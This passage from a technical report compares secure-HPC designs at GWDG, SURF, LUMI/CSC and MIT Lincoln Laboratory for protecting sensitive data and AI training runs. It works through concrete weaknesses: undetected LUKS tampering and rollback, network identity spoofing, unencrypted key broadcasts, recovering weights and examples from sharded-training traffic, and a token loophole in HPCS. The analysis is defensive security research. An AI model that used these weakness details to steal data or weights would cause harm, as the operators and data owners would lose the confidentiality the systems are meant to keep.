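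According to the same page, users should ask the administrator for the private key with which they sign their scripts. This contradicts the papers, in which the signing key never leaves the user's control. The page also has users generate their own key pair and upload the public key to Vault, so the instructions may be muddled and the actual practice may be better. But if administrators do create the signing keys, a valid signature no longer shows that Alice submitted the job. She could easily avoid this by generating the pair herself and sending GWDG only the public key.

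The 2022 design was stronger here because an existing system outside the cluster could confirm the user's identity. It used S/MIME certificates, which many research institutions already issue to staff for signing e-mail.

#### The node's memory

During the job, Alice's data, model and keys are unencrypted in the secure node's memory. The node deletes the volume's key file soon after mounting the volume, but Linux keeps a working copy of the key in memory while the volume is open. The container's key stays in a file in memory for the whole job. Anyone who becomes root on the node can read all of this, and someone who taps the memory hardware can too, with more effort.

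GWDG's staff make a similar admission about a newer system, a research environment with remote desktops for medical data. Quentin, Nolte and Kunkel (2025) write in *HPC-nativer 5-SAFE Trusted Research Environment (TRE) für skalierbare Medizinische Datenanalyse* that an attacker with a zero-day exploit could in theory extract the user's key from memory.

Secure HPC therefore protects well against a user who has gained root, and against an administrator who has rights only on the machines users can reach. It does not protect against the administrators who run the boot system, the images or the key server. At a small centre, the same few people may run all of these systems.

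### One private key per node

In the papers, the key pair belongs to the system image. All nodes in a secure partition start from the same image, so they would share a private key, and the key server recognises them only by address. GWDG's *Secure HPC*, the undated documentation of the running service, instead says that each secure node must authenticate with its own private key before it can get the sensitive data. *Secure Workflow HPC*, GWDG's description of its public code, also tells users to obtain the public key of a particular node, such as agq001.

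Giving each node its own key limits the damage from a theft, because a stolen key decrypts only the scripts meant for that node. But Alice has to know which node will decrypt her script before she submits it, so Slurm can't send the job to whichever secure node is free first.

The meaning of "authenticate" is less clear here. The node may prove its identity to Vault by answering a challenge with its private key. That would fix the weakness of recognising nodes by address, since a machine that took over the address would not have the key. Or GWDG may mean only that the node must decrypt the script to find the token, which was already true in 2022. For the key exchange, the documentation cites the 2022 paper, which describes only the second mechanism. Outsiders can't easily check, because GWDG's current public code covers the user's side and the older server code is in a separate branch.

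Even under the stronger reading, the administrator's route would remain open if the private key is an ordinary file, because any machine with a copy can answer the challenge, whatever software it is running. Preventing this would require attestation, in which the processor itself holds a key and signs a statement about the software it has started.

### Does encryption stop tampering?

Nolte and colleagues write that data integrity should survive even when an attacker has root on the cluster. Ordinary LUKS encryption does not ensure this for the container. An attacker without the key can still alter the encrypted data, though not choose what the altered data will decrypt to, and LUKS will not detect the change. The paper makes a common mistake about disk encryption when it reasons that encrypting the container ensures its integrity because "tampering is only possible if the key is known".

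Sarmiento Sabater's commands set up LUKS with AES in a mode called XTS, which is the usual choice. XTS divides the disk into sectors and each sector into blocks of 16 bytes. It encrypts block $j$ of sector $i$ as

$$C_{i,j} = E_{K_1}(P_{i,j} \oplus T_{i,j}) \oplus T_{i,j},$$

where $P$ is the original block, $C$ is the encrypted one, $E$ is the AES cipher, $\oplus$ combines two strings of bits, and $T_{i,j}$ is a mask computed from a second key and the block's position. The encrypted block is exactly as long as the original, which leaves no room for a code that could reveal a change.

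If an attacker changes one bit of an encrypted 16-byte block, the whole block decrypts to random-looking data, and Linux reports no error. This puts a short run of nonsense in a text dataset, or scrambles eight weights in a file that stores each weight in 2 bytes. Some of those weights may become enormous. The attacker can't write a chosen backdoor into the data this way, but can damage chosen places, and the result would look a lot like a failing disk.

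The formula also doesn't include time, so an old encrypted block put back in its old position decrypts correctly to its old contents. Suppose Alice removes some faulty records from a volume and uploads it again with the same keys. An attacker with root access to the storage system could restore the earlier blocks, including the faulty records. This lets a saboteur insert valid data rather than random damage, but only data that Alice once stored in the same place.

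GWDG's practice of encrypting the data again for each submission reduces this risk. If Alice uses a new key each time, a volume from last week will not open with this week's key. But the results volume changes while the job runs, so an attacker could save an early copy and put it back at the end.

In Sarmiento Sabater's method, Alice encrypts the container with an RSA public key and the node opens it with the matching private key. Anyone with the public key can therefore build a container that the node will open, and people do not usually keep public keys secret. An attacker could use the key to replace Alice's entire container with a malicious one. The malicious program could falsify her results, but the hardened node would limit other harm, since the program could write only to her encrypted volumes and the firewall would block most ways out.

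Alice's signature currently covers only the script, so it does not protect the volumes or the container. She could extend it to them by writing a fingerprint of each file into the script for the node to check before starting the job. Sarmiento Sabater used a similar method in 2021, storing each key in Vault under a fingerprint of the encrypted container. If the node recomputes the fingerprint and uses it to look up the key, it will find no key for an altered container.

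A check at the start is not enough for a large dataset, because the node reads the volume from shared storage throughout the job, and someone with root access to the storage system can change a block after the check. For read-only volumes, the Linux feature dm-verity checks every block against a tree of fingerprints as the node reads it. Alice would only have to sign the fingerprint at the top of the tree.

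Files that change need another method. GWDG's newer research environment encrypts files with AES-256-GCM, which attaches an authentication code to each block, and decryption fails if anyone has altered the block. LUKS has an optional mode that does something similar, but the 2021 commands do not turn it on. Neither method detects a rollback, in which someone replaces a block with an older version, because the old block and its code are still valid together. To detect a rollback, a job would have to compare its checkpoint file with a record of the latest version before resuming. That record would have to be kept where the cluster's administrators can't change it, such as on Alice's own computer.

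## Secure HPC on many nodes: network isolation, encrypted files and measured cost

Training a large model takes many nodes, which exchange data throughout the job. For these jobs, the 2023 version of Secure HPC by Nolte and colleagues retains the encrypted script, the signature and the single-use token. It adds a closed network between the secure nodes, a way to give every node the keys, and several ways for all nodes to write encrypted files at once.

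A site can protect network traffic by encrypting messages between nodes or by separating the secure nodes' traffic from everyone else's. Nolte and colleagues chose separation because encryption delays every message, and even a small delay can slow a program that runs on many nodes. Encryption between nodes is still uncommon on shared clusters. The University of Cologne's RAMSES cluster can encrypt a job's memory, but *Evaluating Trusted Execution Environment Performance for Genome Sequence Alignment* (Keßler, Nieroda and colleagues, 2025) reports that it does not yet support encrypted MPI, the usual message-passing standard, for such jobs on several nodes.

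### Partition keys

GWDG's interconnect was Omni-Path. Like InfiniBand, it lets a site divide one physical network into partitions, and each packet carries its partition's number, called a partition key. Despite the name, this key encrypts nothing. NVIDIA, which makes InfiniBand hardware, describes InfiniBand's keys in its security guidelines as access tokens that play no part in cryptography. An InfiniBand partition key has 16 bits, one of which marks the type of membership, so only 32,768 partitions are possible. An attacker could easily guess a number, but the guess is useless unless the attacker's node belongs to that partition, because network adapters and switches hold tables of each node's partitions and drop packets that do not match.

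A program called the fabric manager (or subnet manager, on InfiniBand) fills these tables over the network. According to Nolte and colleagues, an Omni-Path adapter accepts changes to its table only from the network, not from software on the node. An attacker with root on an ordinary compute node therefore cannot join the secure partition by reconfiguring the adapter.

Cloud companies use the same mechanism to guard against customers whose contracts give them root. Oracle rents out whole machines on InfiniBand and gives each customer's cluster its own partition. Its adapters load only signed firmware, and its switches check each packet's partition again when the packet enters and leaves the network. NVIDIA now sells ready-made security settings that apply partitions across tens of thousands of GPUs.

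GWDG defined three network partitions, for ordinary nodes, secure nodes and storage. A full member of a partition can exchange packets with every other member, while a limited member can exchange them only with full members. GWDG planned to make the storage servers full members of the storage partition and all compute nodes limited members, so that ordinary and secure nodes could both reach their files but not each other. Its fabric manager did not yet support this in its environment, so the team used a workaround that it says gives the same protection with less flexibility.

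The storage servers can communicate with both groups of nodes, so someone with root on a storage server could attack the secure nodes directly. Nolte and colleagues therefore want sites to secure these servers in much the same way as the fabric manager. *Isambard-AI* (2024) describes a British AI supercomputer whose Slingshot network also enforces isolation in hardware, with a label in every packet that reads or writes remote memory. The machine's designers, however, see no route of attack through the storage servers because users run no code there. This is a good argument about users who might gain root, but it does not cover the administrators who maintain the servers.

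### Control of the fabric manager

An attacker with root on an ordinary node could start a rival fabric manager and send the switches false instructions. To prevent this, GWDG gives management traffic its own partition, in which only the real fabric manager's adapter is a full member. InfiniBand needs a further measure because, according to NVIDIA, its partition keys do not apply to the packets that configure the network. Each device can require a management key with every instruction. Oracle gives each device a different management key, changes it daily, and locks the adapters so that a customer's machine cannot send configuration packets.

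Partition membership depends on an adapter's hardware number, and sources disagree about how reliable this number is. Oracle found that root on the host can change it, and NVIDIA's security guidelines warn that an untrusted adapter may report a false one. An NVIDIA developer article, however, calls the number hard-coded and spoofing nearly impossible. If two adapters report the same number, the subnet manager isolates both, so an attacker can take a secure node off the network by copying its number. If the genuine node is switched off, the subnet manager has no duplicate to detect.

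Oracle's solution is a complete list of which adapter belongs on which switch port, based on numbers recorded in the factory. If an adapter appears on the wrong port, the subnet manager disables only that port. Nolte and colleagues recommend that the fabric manager quarantine any node that tries to fake its identity, but do not describe such a list. Omni-Path adapters may also be harder to spoof than InfiniBand ones. That would not help GWDG's newer machines, because KISSKI connects its secure partition by InfiniBand or RoCE, which provides similar direct memory access over Ethernet. KISSKI mentions network segmentation without explaining how it works. GWDG's documentation of Secure HPC does not cover multi-node jobs, so it is unclear how much of the 2023 design is in use.

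None of these measures restrains the people who run the genuine fabric manager, since they can put any node into any partition. GWDG lets only its most privileged administrators log in to that machine. *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions*, NVIDIA's guide for operators, states that the guarantees of its partitioning software hold only if the fabric manager is properly hardened. The GWDG script that updates the key server's list of permitted addresses also changes the fabric manager's configuration, so an administrator who can edit the script could add another machine to both at once.

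### One process fetches the keys

Alice's token works only once, but every node in her job needs the keys, and she may not know in advance how many nodes to create tokens for. Nolte and colleagues therefore use a small program that starts on all of the job's nodes. Process 0 exchanges the token for the keys and broadcasts them to the other processes through the secure partition. Several processes may share a node, so the first on each node to obtain a lock writes the keys to a file in that node's memory and mounts the encrypted volumes. The others skip this step.

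The broadcast is ordinary MPI traffic, which is unencrypted, so a job on several nodes sends its keys across the interconnect in clear text. Someone who records them could open copies of Alice's volumes months later. In a single-node job, the keys cross the network only over an encrypted connection to Vault, the key server. The University of Münster's MUNGE scheme at least encrypts the user's password on its way to each node.

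Encrypting the broadcast would add little overhead because the message is tiny and the job sends it only once. In the published design, all secure nodes share a private key, so process 0 could encrypt the message with the matching public key. This would protect the keys in the message from someone who can only listen to the network, but not from an administrator who has copied the private key from the system image.

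### Encrypted output from many nodes

A LUKS volume acts like a disk, and the file system inside it is usually designed for one machine at a time. Each machine keeps its own record in memory of which blocks are free. If two nodes write to the same volume, both may allocate the same free block, and one will overwrite the other's data without either node detecting it. The file system soon becomes corrupt. Reading is safe, so every node can mount the input volume read-only.

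Nolte and colleagues compare five ways to write output.

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One writer | Process 0 writes everything to one LUKS volume | Output can't go faster than one node can write |
| One volume per node | Each node writes to its own LUKS volume | The user must collect results from as many volumes as there were nodes |
| Encrypted files with new keys | The processes choose a key for each file during the job, and process 0 saves the keys in a LUKS volume | Finding the right keys afterwards is complicated |
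| Encrypted files with a known key | The program encrypts its files with a key that the user chose beforehand | The program or its file library must support encryption |
| Encrypted layer | Every node mounts an encrypting file system on top of the shared storage, with the same key | Processes can't write to the same file in parallel |

A single writer suits small outputs and also works with programs that were never designed for parallel output. An empty 10 GiB volume occupies only 85 MiB. With one volume per node, the job can use the full speed of the parallel file system, but the user may need to change the program and the tools that process its results. Nolte and colleagues advise against choosing new keys during the job because of the complexity.

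They prefer encrypted files with a known key, which they rate highly for speed and convenience. For a training job, this would mean adding encryption to the code that saves checkpoints. The encrypted layer, which they call a good alternative, needs no such change. Its main danger is that a program may write to the wrong directory and leave unencrypted data on the shared storage. A site could prevent this by making only the encrypted directory writable.

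Nodes that write to the same file can lose data because the layer encrypts files in blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes. To change a few bytes, a node must decrypt the whole block, alter it and encrypt it again. If two nodes change different parts of the same block at once, one change can overwrite the other. Training programs can avoid this by having each process save its part of a checkpoint in a separate file, as many already do.

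Nolte and colleagues tested two encrypted layers, eCryptFS and GoCryptFS. GoCryptFS also detects altered blocks, which an ordinary LUKS volume would accept.

GWDG later modified GoCryptFS for its medical research environment. Quentin and colleagues give every file its own key and store these keys on a central server, encrypted with each user's public key. A thief who copies the server's database can't open the files without a user's private key. As of September 2025, they still planned to install this system on HPC nodes.

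### What the protection costs

Nolte and colleagues measured the fixed time that Secure HPC adds to a job by submitting a job that did nothing for ten seconds. They ran it 1,000 times normally and 1,000 times through Secure HPC, with three keys to fetch and two 20 GB volumes to mount. The secure version took 6.63 seconds longer on average, with almost no variation. This is negligible for a training run that lasts days. The test used one node, so it did not include the key broadcast. It also left out the time Alice's computer spends encrypting and uploading her data, which GWDG counts as part of the overhead of every submission.

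Reading and writing encrypted data costs more. The table gives streaming speeds, meaning speeds for long, continuous transfers, from IO500, a standard storage benchmark.

| Test | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| LUKS volume on BeeGFS, one node, writing | 2.8 GiB/s | 0.6 GiB/s |
| The same, reading | 2.2 GiB/s | 0.6 GiB/s |
| LUKS volume in memory, 10 processes, writing | 2.1 GiB/s | 1.6–1.7 GiB/s |
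| eCryptFS on BeeGFS, 10 nodes, writing | 3.8 GiB/s | 3.4 GiB/s |
| GoCryptFS on BeeGFS, 80 nodes, writing | 9.2 GiB/s | 6.0 GiB/s |
| The same, reading | 8.7 GiB/s | 3.2 GiB/s |

BeeGFS is GWDG's parallel file system. For the first test, the team filled 343 of the node's 376 GB of memory to keep Linux's file caching from masking the slowdown. Writing with encryption ran at less than a quarter of the normal speed. Some operations on small files appeared faster with encryption, but only because the node handled them inside the encrypted volume without contacting the BeeGFS servers.

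The node ran an old Linux kernel. BeeGFS did not support the newer kernel the team wanted to try, so they tested it with the volume in memory instead. Encrypted writing then reached about 80% of the unencrypted speed. This is a fair estimate of how much encryption itself slows writing, at least with ten processes writing at once, but it does not show that a newer kernel would fix slow encrypted writing on BeeGFS. Even the unencrypted volume in memory was slower than ordinary writing to BeeGFS over the network. Nolte and colleagues suspect that the loopback device, the part of Linux that makes a file look like a disk, is the cause. If they are right, faster encryption alone would not bring LUKS volumes up to normal speed.

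The encrypted layers avoid the loopback device and let many nodes share the work. With one process on one node, eCryptFS lost 75% of the writing speed. With one process on each of ten nodes, it lost only 8%, presumably because the storage servers were now limiting the speed. GoCryptFS was slower on ten nodes, but the team also tested it on 80 nodes with ten processes each, where it reached about two thirds of the normal writing speed.

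Reading was worse, at 37% of normal speed, which the paper does not discuss. Shared among 80 nodes, 3.2 GiB/s is about 41 MiB/s per node. This is ample for text, since a node processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each, would read 0.4 MB/s. Training on video could need far more.

### The sleep-stage test

Nolte and colleagues also ran a real application, which divides a night's sleep into stages using recordings of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity. They took 100 recordings at random from a European research collection and processed each with and without Secure HPC. The median time was 220 seconds with Secure HPC and 213.5 seconds without it. The secure run was slower for 79 recordings, faster for 17 and equal for 4. The researchers conclude that the secure workflow achieves 97% of normal performance.

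This test provides little evidence about training because the neural networks were already trained. The program loaded a recording, ran the networks on it and plotted the result. It did not compute weight updates, exchange them between nodes or save checkpoints.

It was also a light test of storage, although Nolte and colleagues call it a worst case. The full collection holds recordings of 292 people in 104 GB, or about 0.36 GB per person. Even at the encrypted speed of 0.6 GiB/s, a node could read that in about half a second, and the program then computed for more than three minutes. The 6.5-second difference between the medians is close to the fixed time needed to start a secure job. If each recording ran as a separate job, which the paper does not specify, starting the jobs would account for nearly all of the slowdown.

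The paper reports no measurements of a complete application running on several nodes. Partitioning itself should add almost no overhead, because the switches and adapters check partition keys in hardware. A training job would probably slow down mainly when it loads data and saves checkpoints, and the 80-node figures are a better guide to that slowdown than the 97% figure. However, the 80-node figures come from nodes with Intel processors, and GPU nodes may be connected to storage differently.

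### What an eavesdropper would learn

Nolte and colleagues argue that unencrypted traffic between nodes is a fairly low risk. The traffic consists of intermediate values from a calculation, which they think an outsider is unlikely to find useful. To take part in the exchange, an attacker would also have to pose as one of the job's nodes. They isolate the traffic anyway, partly to stop an attacker from exploiting unknown flaws in the secure nodes.

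The argument is plausible for a weather simulation, where a stream of pressures and temperatures means little without the rest of the program. In AI training, the numbers sent between nodes may be the model's weights. Large models often use sharded training, in which each node stores only part of every layer and fetches the rest from other nodes when it needs it.

Take a tiny layer with two inputs and two outputs, shared between nodes A and B. It computes $y = Wx + b$, where $x$ is the input, $b$ is currently zero, and

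$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1.2 \\ 2.0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Node A stores the first row of the layer's weight matrix, and node B stores the second. Each node needs the whole matrix to process its own examples, so A sends 0.5 and −1.2 to B, and B sends 2.0 and 0.3 to A. Anyone who records both messages has all the layer's weights.

Suppose A's training example is $x = (3, 1)$. The layer's output is $(0.3, 6.3)$. If the correct output is $(0.1, 6.7)$, the error is $\delta = (0.2, -0.4)$. Training uses the gradient, which shows how the loss, a measure of the error, changes with each weight. If the loss $L$ is half the sum of the squared errors, then

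$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta x^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ -1.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta.$$

Node B updates the second row, so A sends it −1.2 and −0.4 for that row and −0.4 for the second entry of $b$. The eavesdropper divides the first two numbers by the third and gets 3 and 1, which is A's training example.

Real training protects the examples somewhat better. A node adds up the gradients of many examples before sending them, so this division would give only a mixture. In deeper layers, $x$ is an intermediate result rather than the original data. The weights have no such protection. If a team shards a 70-billion-weight model across all its nodes, every node must receive the parts it lacks at each step. A recording of one node's incoming and outgoing traffic during a single step would then contain all 140 GB of working weights.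 It would not normally include the optimizer state, because each node keeps its own part and doesn't send it.

Other ways of dividing the work reveal less. If every node has a full copy of the model, only gradients cross the network. An eavesdropper who knew the starting weights, perhaps because the team was adapting a public model, could still repeat the updates. Stealing a checkpoint would usually be easier, though, because repeating the updates requires the training settings and a recording of every gradient.

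An attacker with root on an ordinary node normally can't record this traffic, because the switches deliver each packet only to its destination. The partition also stops that attacker from sending packets to the secure nodes. The fabric manager sets the routes that packets take, so its administrator could try to redirect traffic through another machine, or add a machine to the partition and attack the secure nodes from there. Someone who controls a switch or can tap a cable could intercept traffic without using the fabric manager.

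Someone who can redirect the traffic may also be able to alter it. Packets carry checksums to catch transmission errors, but an attacker who changes a packet can recalculate its checksum. A saboteur could change weights or gradients this way without touching a file, so Alice's signature and the authentication codes on her stored data would not detect the change.

Encrypting the traffic and adding an authentication code to each message would prevent theft and tampering on the network. The objection about delay is weaker for training than for many simulations, because training tends to send large messages. The volume of traffic is a bigger problem, because a single 400-gigabit network port can carry 50 GB a second, about twenty times the 2.3 GiB/s that an encryption benchmark reached on GWDG's test node. Many processor cores could share the encryption, but they would then have less time for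 the training job.

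## Virtual clusters at SURF and encrypted containers on LUMI

GWDG built Secure HPC on a cluster whose boot images and network it could change. Two other projects tried to protect sensitive jobs while leaving the supercomputer largely unchanged. SURF, which operates the Dutch national supercomputer, gave each research project a private cluster of virtual machines. CSC, the Finnish computing centre that hosts LUMI, worked with the computer maker HPE on a system that encrypts containers and data. The system is meant to release the keys only to a named user on a named node.

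### A private cluster inside a Slurm job

Statistics Netherlands holds confidential government records on the country's people, households and companies, and lets researchers analyse them in a closed environment. That environment was too small for some projects. One calculation by Delft researchers took four months there but a week on 24 nodes of SURF's supercomputer, Cartesius. *Secure Platform for Processing Sensitive Data on Shared HPC Systems* (Scheerman, Zarrabi et al., 2021) describes the platform the Delft researchers used, the ODISSEI Secure Supercomputer (OSSC).

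OSSC consists of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that each have their own operating system and run as programs on a real computer, the host. SURF starts them with PCOCC (Private Cloud on a Compute Cluster), a tool from the French research organisation CEA.

The private cluster starts as an ordinary job in Cartesius's Slurm queue, and Slurm allocates nodes to it. PCOCC then starts the virtual machines on those nodes, links them through a virtual network, and records technical details of the cluster in a central database. Each machine boots a standard cloud image. A configuration service in a separate management cluster then installs the software, creates the users and sets up the firewall. Once setup is finished, the firewall cuts the machine off from both the internet and the configuration service. Researchers submit their jobs to a second copy of Slurm inside the virtual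 cluster.

Each project keeps one small virtual machine running so that researchers can always reach their files, and adds virtual machines that fill whole nodes when it needs to compute. In 2021, researchers had to request these larger machines by e-mail. During the pilot, the whole environment could run for only five days at a time, because that was the longest job Cartesius allowed.

Every project has its own virtual network and its own InfiniBand partition. The data are on a separate file system running Lustre, which is parallel and common on supercomputers. This storage is in another InfiniBand partition, where only the file server is a full member. GWDG had planned the same arrangement for its own storage. Researchers can enter only through Statistics Netherlands, using a VPN and a remote desktop that blocks copy and paste. The agency's staff check every result before it leaves.

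Much of this guards against the researchers, who might otherwise take the data home. It would also hinder a thief inside a team that trains a model. But the check on results would be awkward, because nobody can judge 140 gigabytes of weights by looking at them, as a person can judge whether a table of averages identifies anyone.

### Root on the host

Scheerman and colleagues do not claim that OSSC resists an attacker with root on the host, and nothing in their design would stop one. A virtual machine runs as an ordinary program on the host, so root can read its memory. Root can also pause the virtual machine, save its entire state to a file and resume it, and the researchers using it might notice only a short stall.

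According to the paper, a user without special privileges runs the virtual machines on the host. This protects the host, because an attacker who breaks out of a virtual machine has only an ordinary user's privileges and must exploit another flaw to become root. This setup does not protect the virtual machine from someone who is already root on the host.

Root could also read the files, because OSSC stored them unencrypted with ordinary Unix permissions. Root on the file server could read them directly, and root on a host could get at them through the virtual machine. Lustre logged access to the data, but not reads of a virtual machine's memory. Scheerman and colleagues listed storage encryption as future work, but even with encryption, root on the host could take the key from the virtual machine's memory.

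An attacker with root on another compute node is in a weaker position, because the InfiniBand partitions separate that node from the project's traffic. But the attacker could hide a program on the node and wait for Slurm to assign the node to a sensitive job. OSSC runs on Cartesius's ordinary nodes, and the paper mentions no reboot or inspection of a host before a virtual machine starts there, so the program could still be present. Nolte and colleagues reduce this risk by starting their secure nodes from a separate image. The small permanent machines are an even better target, since several projects' machines can share one physical node.

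SURF controlled its own staff by contract, and its data managers and their supervisors signed confidentiality statements. In a study that linked DNA profiles to government records, SURF acted as a trusted third party and processed data that the two owners could not show each other, so the aim was never to exclude SURF's staff from the data. The pilot platform also passed a penetration test by a security company. Scheerman and colleagues don't describe what access the testers started with, so the result doesn't show whether the platform could protect data from someone with root on the host.

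### What the virtual machines cost

SURF ran standard benchmarks on OSSC and on ordinary Cartesius nodes, five times each.

| Test | Nodes | OSSC's performance relative to ordinary nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1 | 98% |
| HPCG, a typical scientific calculation | 1 to 8 | 96–97% |
| AllReduce, which combines results from all processes | 1 to 8 | 92–98% |
| Reading files | 1 to 8 | 94–101% |
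| Writing files | 1 | 98% |
| Writing files | 8 | 55% |

Computation and message passing lose little performance because each virtual machine has direct access to the host's InfiniBand card. This is encouraging for AI training because many jobs combine their gradients with AllReduce, a message-passing operation. However, SURF tested only CPU nodes, and at most eight of them.

The drop in writing speed remained unexplained, but eight nodes still wrote up to 11.6 GB a second. At that speed, saving the 980 GB checkpoint of a 70-billion-weight model would take about 84 seconds, against roughly 46 seconds without virtual machines. For a job that saves once an hour, the extra 38 seconds or so would add up to about 1% of its time.

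### A job through HPCS

LUMI's operators meant from the start to accept sensitive work. *Cyber Security Statement for LUMI* (Kaila, 2021) states that the machine "strives to provide capabilities to process and store sensitive data". A year later, HPE, CSC and the chip maker AMD had a first demonstration that ran speech recognition software on encrypted input. *Secure Workflows for HPC* (Richardson, 2022) reports that the data were decrypted only in a compute node's memory, with keys that worked once and only from one node. Richardson named a more secure hardware platform as the next step.

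CSC and HPE released the code in March 2024 as HPCS, which is described mainly in the project's README, CSC's *HPCS High Performance Computing Secured* (2024). HPCS stores keys in Vault, as GWDG does, but the job obtains an identity when it starts, so its script doesn't have to carry a secret token. The identity comes from SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, a standard for giving identities to programs. A SPIRE agent runs on each machine. The central SPIRE server first checks the machine, and the agent then checks which program, or which user's program, is requesting an identity. If both checks succeed, the program receives a signed identity document that it can show to Vault.

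The project's architecture notes (revision *job preparation sequence diagram + some fixs*) describe how a job is prepared. Alice runs a client on her laptop to encrypt her container and dataset. The client obtains an identity from SPIRE that lets it write the keys to Vault but not read them. It then sends the HPCS server a description of who may read them, for example user `alice` on node `nid003044`. The server registers an identity for that combination in SPIRE and writes a Vault policy that lets that identity read the keys. The client uploads the encrypted files to LUMI, each with a small information file giving the identity and the key's location in Vault.

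A third command generates the batch script and submits it. It also creates a key pair for the results and copies only the encryption key to LUMI. When Slurm starts the job, the node launches a SPIRE agent, obtains the identity, fetches the container's key and decrypts the container. A program inside the container then logs in to Vault separately to get the dataset's key. When the work is done, the program encrypts the results.

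This arrangement protects finished results well, since the key that decrypts them is never on LUMI. It suits training less well, because a training job has to read its own checkpoints after a restart and can't decrypt them with a key that only encrypts. Alice would have to download the checkpoint, decrypt it and upload it again as input, or give the job a second key.

She also has to choose a node in advance, as with GWDG's per-node keys, and a job on hundreds of nodes would need a policy covering all of them.

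#### Who can change the job

HPCS does not encrypt or sign the batch script. An attacker with root on Slurm's controller could add a line that copies the decrypted dataset to a readable directory. The altered script would still run as Alice on the right node, so Vault would release the keys. Sarmiento Sabater found much the same attack in his own design in 2021.

At the start of every job, the node also downloads HPCS's code from GitHub, along with the programs that decrypt the files. Anyone who could alter the repository or redirect the download could replace the software that handles the keys.

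The HPCS server can create and change any access policy in Vault, so anyone with root on that server effectively has access to every user's keys. The README's installation instructions also set up Vault with a single unlock key, whereas Sarmiento Sabater had suggested three keys held by three people. A site could easily change that setting, but limiting the HPCS server's power would be harder because the server has to write policies.

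### What LUMI could not provide

CSC and HPE wanted HPCS to run on LUMI without any changes by its administrators. A section of the README dated March 2024 describes the drawbacks of this approach.

The largest gap was in verifying a node's identity. A machine can prove its identity with a TPM, a security chip that keeps a private key inside itself, but LUMI had none available to the project. The project's developers therefore used what they call a dummy endpoint, which gave anyone a token for joining SPIRE as a node.

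The README mentions no check that ties a token to a real node, so an attacker could start a SPIRE agent on another machine, collect a token and join. The agent reports which user is running a program, so an attacker who controls it can report that the user is Alice. Everything else the attacker needs is on LUMI's file system, where the information files are stored next to the encrypted data. Root access to a single compute node, even one not involved in Alice's job, would probably have been enough to copy the data and obtain the keys.

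With a TPM, the attacker would have to get into the node that Alice had named. This would help against a user who has gained root on another node. It wouldn't stop anyone with root on the named node, because HPCS recognises users by their Unix identity, which root can assume. CSC lists memory-encrypting processors, which support attestation, as a future way to check nodes.

The second gap was that the developers could not get encrypted containers to run on LUMI, though they tried several combinations of Apptainer and Singularity, two closely related container programs for HPC. Both programs can run a container that stays encrypted on disk while it is in use, but this requires either root access or user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives an ordinary user root-like rights only inside a container. LUMI's users can't have root access, and its administrators had disabled user namespaces because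 the feature exposes more of the operating system to attack.

They used two weaker measures instead. The container file stays encrypted in storage, and the node decrypts it just before starting the container. Inside the container, selected directories use GoCryptFS, the encrypting file system that GWDG also tested, so that the node never writes the input data or results to disk in clear text.

An attacker with root on the node can copy the decrypted container, including Alice's training code, or alter it just before it starts. But that attacker could do nearly as much with an encrypted container, because its key has to be in memory while it runs. The fallback exposes more than an encrypted container would to someone who finds leftover files after the job. User namespaces would not have been worth enabling on LUMI if they had made it easier for ordinary users to become root, since root access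 defeats the encryption anyway. CSC did not expect to enable them in the near future.

Its developers also admit that the check on Alice's laptop is weak. SPIRE identifies the laptop by its public internet address, and an attacker can fake the identifier of the container in which the client runs. CSC sees no threat to confidentiality because a client can only write keys. This may underestimate the risk, because the client also sends the HPCS server the list of who may read a key. Someone posing as Alice's client might be able to add their own account to that list.

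The public code last changed in May 2025.

### CSC's advice on sensitive data in 2026

CSC still does not recommend LUMI for data of this kind. Its clearest statement is on the website of the Language Bank of Finland (Kielipankki), whose technical side CSC maintains. As of June, Kielipankki's *Processing Sensitive Data via CSC Services* (2026) calls CSC's supercomputers unsuitable for very sensitive data, such as personal medical records or state secrets, and advises caution with any personal data. This covers both LUMI and Finland's new national supercomputer, Roihu, which CSC's *Roihu* describes as a machine for both AI and simulation.

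The reasons would apply to most clusters. Neither the shared file system nor the traffic between compute nodes is encrypted. A user who gains administrator rights, perhaps through a zero-day, can read every other user's files. LUMI has no security features beyond the standard ones, and Roihu adds only login certificates that users must renew daily with a second factor.

*Technical and Organisational Measures* (LUMI, 2026), dated 24 June, lists LUMI's protections. They include Unix file permissions, encrypted connections for users, confidentiality agreements for staff who handle personal data, and separate administrators for the network, the data centre and the systems. The list does not include encrypted storage. The data processing agreement (LUMI, 2026) bars users from supplying certain sensitive personal data unless their service agreement allows it. The *General Terms of Use* (LUMI, 2026)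 leave users to check whether the service is secure enough for confidential content, and allow LUMI to access that content to keep the service secure and working.

The data guidelines that the LUMI AI Factory, a service for AI users, issued in February sound more welcoming because they offer environments for processing sensitive data (LUMI AIF, 2026). These may be CSC's separate Sensitive Data Services, where researchers work in virtual machines without an internet connection. CSC manages the encryption keys there, and Kielipankki acknowledges that administrators with very high privileges could in theory obtain them. Administrators of cPouta, another CSC service for virtual machines, could copy users' machines, although policy forbids it. The virtual desktops in Sensitive Data Services also have no GPUs, according to CSC's *SD Desktop*, so researchers could not train a large model on them.

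To give these users more computing power, CSC offered selected projects a tool called sdsi-client, which sends jobs from the virtual desktop to the older supercomputer Puhti. The data are encrypted in transit, then decrypted onto the local disk of a node reserved for that job. CSC rates this as safer than a normal Puhti job but less safe than the virtual desktop. Jobs can use GPUs, but each runs on a single node. The tool never reached full production on Puhti, which CSC is now shutting down. CSC is working on encrypted processing on Roihu, with LUMI to follow, and is piloting another way to move data between a user's own computer and LUMI. HPCS would fit the description of that pilot but isn't named on the page.

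The Language Bank's advice assumes data whose leak would be unwelcome but not catastrophic, such as part of a copyrighted collection, as opposed to company secrets. It would therefore not cover a commercial developer's unreleased weights. Theft is a smaller risk for an open model like Apertus, since the developers intend to publish the weights, and LUMI's terms normally require researchers to publish their results. Sabotage still matters for such a model, perhaps more than for a private one, because many people will download it.

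### User separation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, address a different problem in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*. They aim to make each user feel alone on the cluster. They argue that nearly every HPC user writes software, few write it securely, and a centre can't fix all their programs, so the system has to contain the damage.

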